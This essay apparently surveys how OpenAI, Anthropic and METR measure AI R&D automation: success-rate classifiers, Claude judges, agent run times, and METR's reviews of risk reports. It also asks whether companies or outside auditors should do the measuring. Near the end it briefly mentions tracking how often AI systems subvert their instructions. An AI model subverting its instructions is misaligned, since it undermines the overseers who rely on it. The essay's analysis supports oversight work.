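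Reading much more of their agents' output would be impractical for employees. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

### OpenAI's rate of unaided success

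OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

OpenAI outlined its method in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). An AI agent, which OpenAI calls an "agentic classifier", sorted the researchers' sessions into successes and failures. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person, so it did not have to time anyone. The November figures probably come from much the same procedure.

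The September results leave out every task whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the success rate considerably. Suppose that of 100 sessions, 35 clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 25 were unclear. The reported rate would be 35 out of 75, or 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 60%. Tasks with clear outcomes are probably also easier for agents, because training rewards models most reliably on tasks that software can check.

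OpenAI cautions that researchers changed what they delegated between March and October. The success rate can therefore change even if the agents don't. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and 10% of it was checks, the overall success rate would be 0.1 × 79 + 0.9 × 25, or about 30%. If checks grew to 39% of the work, the rate would rise to about 46% without any improvement in the agents.

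Something like this may have happened, because OpenAI's September report found that researchers were using agents much more for monitoring runs and for technical help. The bias could also go the other way, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder jobs of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI could reduce the problem by calculating a success rate for each kind of task and combining them with the same weights every month, although tasks of the same kind might still get harder.

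OpenAI's agents succeeded alone at 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. This looks low beside METR's November finding that the best models had a 50% time horizon of about a working week. If the two measures were equivalent, the time horizon in OpenAI's daily work would be about three hours, less than a tenth of METR's figure.

The two measures are not equivalent. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, while a researcher's request often leaves out things that a colleague would know. METR bases its human times on people new to the work, so a task that took one of them a day might take an OpenAI researcher a few hours. METR also leaves the agent alone until it finishes, while a researcher can step in at any time, whether because the agent is stuck or only to suggest a better idea.

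In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Including the tasks completed with help would therefore more than double the success rate for tasks of that length. The higher rate is arguably more relevant to how much agents speed up research, since a one-line correction takes little time. The lower rate is better for judging how close the agents are to doing research without people.

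Some of OpenAI's evidence doesn't depend on a classifier. Researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the traffic. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't measure success rates, but the researchers are presumably getting help elsewhere.

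### Claude as the judge of Anthropic's sessions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses a Claude judge to score the company's own Claude Code sessions. A session succeeds if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI groups them by how long they would take a person, and the two judges have different instructions. These results therefore don't show that Anthropic's agents are better than OpenAI's.

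A session without corrections is also ambiguous, because the user may have been satisfied, given up, or missed a bug that caused trouble a week later. Anthropic has some evidence of how much a reader of code can miss. In a retrospective analysis, it found that an automated Claude review would have missed roughly two-thirds of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website, though these were probably harder to find than most because they had already got past Anthropic's engineers.

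Anthropic also tried to measure whether Claude could steer an investigation, which an agent must do to work alone for long. It found 129 moments when a researcher set off in an unhelpful direction during sessions on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

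Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose moments where the researcher could have done better, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than the researchers.

Letting the judge see the end of the session was sensible, since AI judges do better when they have something to compare the work with. But the record shows only the results of the researcher's choice. Nobody carried out Claude's suggestions, so the judge could still prefer a plausible one that would have wasted a whole day. Anthropic could test for this by trying some of the suggestions.

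In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams to estimate overall productivity. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

Anthropic has estimated that productivity gains would have to be about ten times larger than those it observed to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a much smaller gain would be enough, and its author guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times faster. If the fourfold gain is real and equivalent to working four times faster, Anthropic would already be close to a doubling by this estimate, but by its own it would need a gain of about fortyfold. Even a perfect measurement of staff productivity would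 not settle the disagreement, which is about how much other constraints, such as computing power, slow research.

### How long users let Claude Code run

Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code timed how long the agent ran without interruption, which requires no AI judge. The longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

How long Claude works alone depends on what users permit as well as on what it can do. A run can get longer because Claude can do more before it gets stuck, but also because users have stopped approving each action or have started to assign bigger jobs, which the previous model might have handled just as well.

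According to the newsletter MarketNews, the figure rose from September 2025 to January 2026, fell when the number of users suddenly doubled, and recovered after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The new users are the easiest explanation for the fall. They probably gave Claude smaller jobs or watched it more closely, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that Claude became less capable.

Even a change in the model can move the run time in a misleading direction. A run takes half as long if a new model does the same work twice as fast, but longer if the model gets stuck repeating the same steps. Because the study's figure covers only the longest thousandth of runs, a small group of heavy users could also raise it while everyone else worked as before.

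How much Claude does alone also depends on who gives the instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. The same model may therefore look more autonomous at a company full of experts, such as Anthropic, than elsewhere.

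Anthropic could run an experiment to separate what a model is able to do alone from what users allow it to do. If it gave randomly chosen users the old model and the rest the new one, with the same settings, any difference in the runs would come from the models. Over the following weeks, users of the better model would probably learn to trust it with more, and Anthropic could measure that effect too.

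### METR's review of a risk report

In May 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's own research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In its summary, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

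Small surveys are particularly weak evidence that something is rare. If 20 randomly chosen employees all said that a model could not replace a researcher, as many as 14% of the whole staff might still think it could, and they might be the ones who had learned to use it best.

METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had considered what would happen if a model fully automated R&D, but METR said AI could greatly accelerate research well before then, which might also be dangerous.

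METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports since the model's release that it had automated R&D in any important field. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

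Readers of the February report could check even less than METR could. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey, internal tests of AI research ability, and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review seems to have had an effect. METR also advised the company to survey more people, ask better questions, and publish other evidence that might give earlier warning of rapid progress.

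### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR went much further in the autumn. Between 12 August and 29 October, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which it used mostly to analyse data. So an AI, probably Claude, did some of the work even in this outside review.

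On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

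| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth of AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

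METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help and 2 times with it. AI's share is the number that matters most for recursive self-improvement, but it is also the least certain, because more computing power and staff speed up progress too, and no benchmark can separate their effects from AI's.

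News coverage left out some of the qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers only abilities on well-specified tasks, where models have improved fastest.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a reasonable aim, especially in a report about the dangers of acceleration. METR could share its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers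 have to trust its judgment of the hidden evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. An outside expert who suspects that a shortage of computing power will soon slow Anthropic down therefore cannot check whether METR properly considered that possibility.

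The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument untenable, but nobody outside the company can test those models to confirm the scores.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. This is one reason to take its conclusion seriously, because bias toward the expected result would have led METR to report a lower number.

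### What Anthropic had told the public

METR's access also made it possible to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

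The public statement was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it gave readers too little idea of how close the estimate was to two. METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for accelerating R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. After reading the November assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it by then.

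### Who should do the measuring

There are good reasons for companies to do much of this measurement themselves. They have the records and the unreleased models, can ask their own staff what happened, and can repeat a measurement every month. METR's assessment took eleven weeks and covered one company. Claude's share of Anthropic's R&D had grown from under 1% to 26% in six months, so a thorough annual audit could be badly out of date for most of the year.

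But companies have a stake in the results, and they can benefit from either high or low figures. A high figure makes a company's models look impressive to customers. It can also support a political argument, such as the call by Anthropic's chief executive for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. A low figure helps a company stay below the thresholds in its own safety policy. Readers therefore can't correct for self-interest by assuming that every figure is too high.

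OpenAI's "automated research intern" shows how much freedom a company has when it evaluates its own models. In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building such an intern by that month. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, made the measurements and announced the result. The definition also includes no success rate, so a system that completed only one in five of these tasks might meet it.

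A company can mislead outsiders by choosing which results to publish, even if every published number is right. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI R&D as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. If a company can stop publishing a measure when the trend becomes embarrassing, outsiders will mostly see measures that make it look good.

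Outside evaluators are not completely independent either. METR needed Anthropic's permission for access, and a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in August despite METR's criticism in May, which is encouraging, but a less cooperative company might have reacted differently. An evaluator also depends on the company to show it the relevant records, and may not know what to ask for.

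Both companies say they want more outside scrutiny. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. The evaluators would monitor measures such as the 26% and report incidents. Using several organisations would help with the redactions, because readers who can't see the evidence could at least learn whether different experts drew the same conclusion from it. OpenAI thinks companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain METR's full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

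*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies and third parties track a broader set of measures, including how researchers divide their time, how much R&D spending goes to capital such as computing power, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. An auditor could check spending against accounts and invoices without relying on an AI's opinion of its own work. Counting subversion is harder because someone or something must first find the incidents.

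Auditors will need AI tools of their own, because no outside team can read a billion agent decisions. METR's complaints about the staff survey suggest what it would want from such tools. It asked for more cases, finer distinctions between answers, and questions that don't steer the respondent. A Claude judge that rates R&D tasks needs all of these just as much. METR also objected that Anthropic had recorded a missing answer as a "no". An AI rater that has to choose a level for every task can make the same mistake on a much larger scale unless it is allowed to answer "unclear".

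An auditor must also be able to trace a rating back to the work it describes. For Anthropic's index, auditors would open a random sample of the 15,000 tasks, read the records Claude relied on, and ask the employees involved who led the work. If each task took half an hour, two auditors could check 150 in about a week. This sample would let them estimate the share of wrong ratings to within about 8 percentage points. They would need to see only the sampled records, not the company's research plans.
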